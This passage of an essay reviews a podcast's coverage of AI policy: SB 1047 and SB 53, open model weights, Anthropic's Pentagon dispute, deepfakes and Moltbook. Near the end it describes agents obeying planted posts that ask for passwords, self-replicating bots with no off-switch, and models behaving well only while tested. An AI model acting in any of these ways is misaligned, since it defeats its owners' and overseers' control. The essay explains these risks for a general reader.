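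He also called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. But Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, which would be odd if they expected to benefit.

On America's lead, Midha argued that rival countries weren't slowing down and that SB 1047 amounted to the country waging war on itself. Wiener replied that the bill asked the largest developers for safety tests they had already promised to carry out. If they were keeping those promises, the bill should have added little delay. Its requirement to guard models against theft would also have helped keep them from foreign governments.

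Midha wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate the models. Wiener discussed that choice with the law professor Kevin Frazier (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024). Punishing misuse works well for fraud, where there is a culprit and a court can order compensation, but much less well for an engineered epidemic, since only the developers could have tested the model beforehand.

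Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. By then, Frazier said on Lawfare, it had become a "litmus test" for membership of the AI safety community. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, whereas Midha had feared it would cover too many.

Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. A month later, Wiener went on Lawfare to discuss the lessons of his earlier defeat. SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they handle catastrophic risks. That revenue threshold addresses much of the worry about start-ups. The law can't test Midha's prediction of an exodus, because Wiener left out the liability that was supposed to cause it.

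The worry about start-ups came up again two months after the veto, in episode 34, when Wolfe and Lands discussed Donald Trump's coming term without a guest. The Next Wave's notes to the episode include the point that regulation "may favor big companies, hinder startups". Only the hosts were talking, so at least one of them probably found the argument worth repeating. Nothing else in the notes is as close to a reply to Midha.

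### Open models and national security

Three weeks before Midha's appearance, the hosts discussed open-source AI and national security with the programmer Mariya Sha. On the show, "open source" usually means that anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The security objection is that a company cannot recall weights once it has published them. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, and can run it where its maker cannot monitor it.

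Part of the case for open models is that if a handful of companies keep the best models to themselves, everyone else has to accept their prices, rules and access to private conversations. HubSpot lists transparency and surveillance among the conversation's topics. Another line is about a free supercomputer from "Janssen", probably Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who gave one to OpenAI in 2016. OpenAI was then a non-profit that promised to share its research, but it later kept the details of its main models secret.

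Midha said the current wave of AI would not exist without open source. His main example was the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google published and OpenAI built on. But Google had published an idea, and SB 1047 did not limit publishing research. The dispute was over finished models powerful enough to be dangerous. Midha also wanted to speed up open source so that America stays ahead, but rivals can download the same models.

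His argument about responsibility was stronger. He compared the bill to making a car manufacturer pay for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. Wiener's amendments shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model, but removing its safeguards can cost a tiny fraction of that. A company that releases a model's weights cannot prevent this, and it might have had to convince a court that releasing them was reasonable.

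### Surveillance and the Pentagon

Surveillance became a much larger subject in March 2026, when Wolfe and Joe Fier discussed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon for a good part of episode 99. Lands had stopped appearing by then, so the conversations from that year reflect only the views of Wolfe and his new partners.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already supplying the American military but refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded with an ultimatum in late February. Stephanie Pell, a guest on a Brookings podcast about the dispute, called this "a terrible way to make public policy", given the high stakes of both issues.

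Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't give way. By 28 February the government had moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune. Chatham House's *AI wars* (2026) notes that the label is normally for Chinese or Russian firms that might compromise American security. The label bars a company from federal contracts and can cut it off from other businesses that work with the government. The designation became formal in the first week of March, and Oreskovic (2026) reported on 10 March that Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and other federal agencies.

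Wolfe and Fier seem to have been recording episode 99 as the news changed. HubSpot Media's list of topics starts with the Pentagon "targeting" Anthropic, then turns to an image generator, and half an hour later comes back to Anthropic with "Trump Blacklists Anthropic AI". One of the early topics is AI "amplifying" government surveillance. The government can already buy a lot of personal data, including records of where people's phones have been, but it has never had enough analysts to read it all. A model that can read everything removes that limit without any change in the law, so a promise to use AI only for lawful purposes offers less protection than it seems.

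The publisher's description is sympathetic to Anthropic, presenting it as taking a stand and facing "the price of saying no". That may reflect what Wolfe and Fier said, but another topic line, "Shared Goals, Different Paths", suggests a more even discussion. The following week they discussed the controversy over OpenAI's deal and Claude's sudden rise in popularity, which included customers moving from ChatGPT. The notes link that rise to the dispute, in which Anthropic had lost a customer in Washington.

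SB 1047 was a government's attempt to restrict AI companies, whereas in the Pentagon dispute a company wanted to restrict a government. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had spent years calling for more official oversight of AI, and in a commentary recorded on 25 March, Wiblin (2026) asked whether he was a hypocrite for opposing the Pentagon. He feared that the Pentagon's label could "effectively murder" Anthropic if it stuck. A person can consistently want a legislature to set safety rules for everyone and object when a minister punishes one supplier for its contract terms. But the Pentagon also had a point, because few people would want a private company to decide what an elected government's army may do. Anthropic's limits would have been more secure, and more legitimate, as an act of Congress.

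### Fakes

The hosts discussed deceptive images in episode 21, in the summer of 2024. By February 2026 the concern had moved to video. Wolfe and Fier discussed Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and one of their topics was "why we now default to skepticism". Doubting everything protects people from being fooled, but it also makes it easier for anyone caught on camera to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

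Victor Riparbelli, whose company Synthesia sells lifelike AI presenters, had suggested a policy for this to Wolfe and Maria Gharib a month earlier. HubSpot Media summarizes it as "Regulating AI Outputs, Not Inputs". This is close to Midha's position, and it works better for fakes than for weapons, because a fraudulent video has a victim and usually someone to prosecute, and the law can forbid it without deciding how anyone trains a model. The policy also suits Synthesia, which would rather be held responsible for its customers' videos than for its training data.

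### Moltbook

Wolfe and Gharib's discussion of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch, had the most alarming episode title of 2026. Some of the posts were about overthrowing humanity. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Inside the New Social Media Platform for AI Agents* (2026) quotes one of them: "We are not tools. We are the new gods."

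This is weak evidence that the agents wanted anything of the kind. Language models have learned from many stories about rebellious machines, and a forum for AI agents is an obvious cue to write another. People could also tell their agents what to post. One of the main questions in *Claws and Effect*, a podcast episode from the American law firm Paul, Weiss, was how far the agents were acting on their own. The notes to Wolfe and Gharib's episode attribute most of the activity to humans.

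The security problems were real no matter who wrote the posts. Wolfe and Gharib discussed cryptocurrency scams and exposed API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. Someone who finds an agent's key may be able to impersonate it or run up charges in its owner's name. Agents on a network also read posts by strangers and, unlike people, cannot reliably tell information from instructions, so an agent may obey a post telling readers to send their passwords somewhere. If that agent can open its owner's email, the attacker can get in without breaking any code.

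Meta bought Moltbook within about five weeks of the episode. When Wolfe and Fier discussed the purchase in March, their concerns were mostly commercial, such as whether agents would replace human creators and how to market products to agents that make purchases for their owners.

### Slowing down and losing control

The notes to the Moltbook episode also mention "self-replicating bots with no off-switch". An agent that copies itself onto other computers could keep running after its owner has stopped the original. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the most powerful models, but only the copies they controlled.

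Two weeks later, in episode 98, Wolfe and Fier discussed what HubSpot Media's description calls "the ongoing debate about slowing down AI before it accelerates beyond human control". The topic "AI Debate: Polarized or Balanced?" took up nearly ten minutes, more than most subjects get on the show. The wording suggests that they weighed both sides, but the notes don't record which one either man favoured.

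The case for slowing down rests on the chance that AI will improve itself faster than people can check the results, as in the argument from AGI to ASI. Testing takes time, and a model that can recognize a test may behave well only while it is being watched. The usual objection is that a company that spends three extra months on safety lets a rival that doesn't gain three months on it. This makes "Cautious Race to AGI", a topic from the end of the Moltbook episode, hard to put into practice. A law could hold every American company to the same pace, but Midha's point about foreign rivals would still apply, and only an international agreement would address it.

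Midha called it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue and build weapons of mass destruction, and said they were "no different than databases". That comparison was already doubtful in 2024 and is even less convincing now. A database returns what someone asks for, but an agent is given a goal and chooses its own steps, some of which its owner may never have considered.

Loss of control was therefore a subject on the show, at least for Wolfe. Human extinction doesn't appear in the notes to the twelve episodes of 2026, the conversations with Sha and Midha, or the post-election discussion in episode 34. One topic near the end of that discussion, directly after the line about AGI leading to ASI, is "Optimistic about AI and future advancements". Whichever host was speaking was still optimistic despite the prospect of machines far more capable than people.
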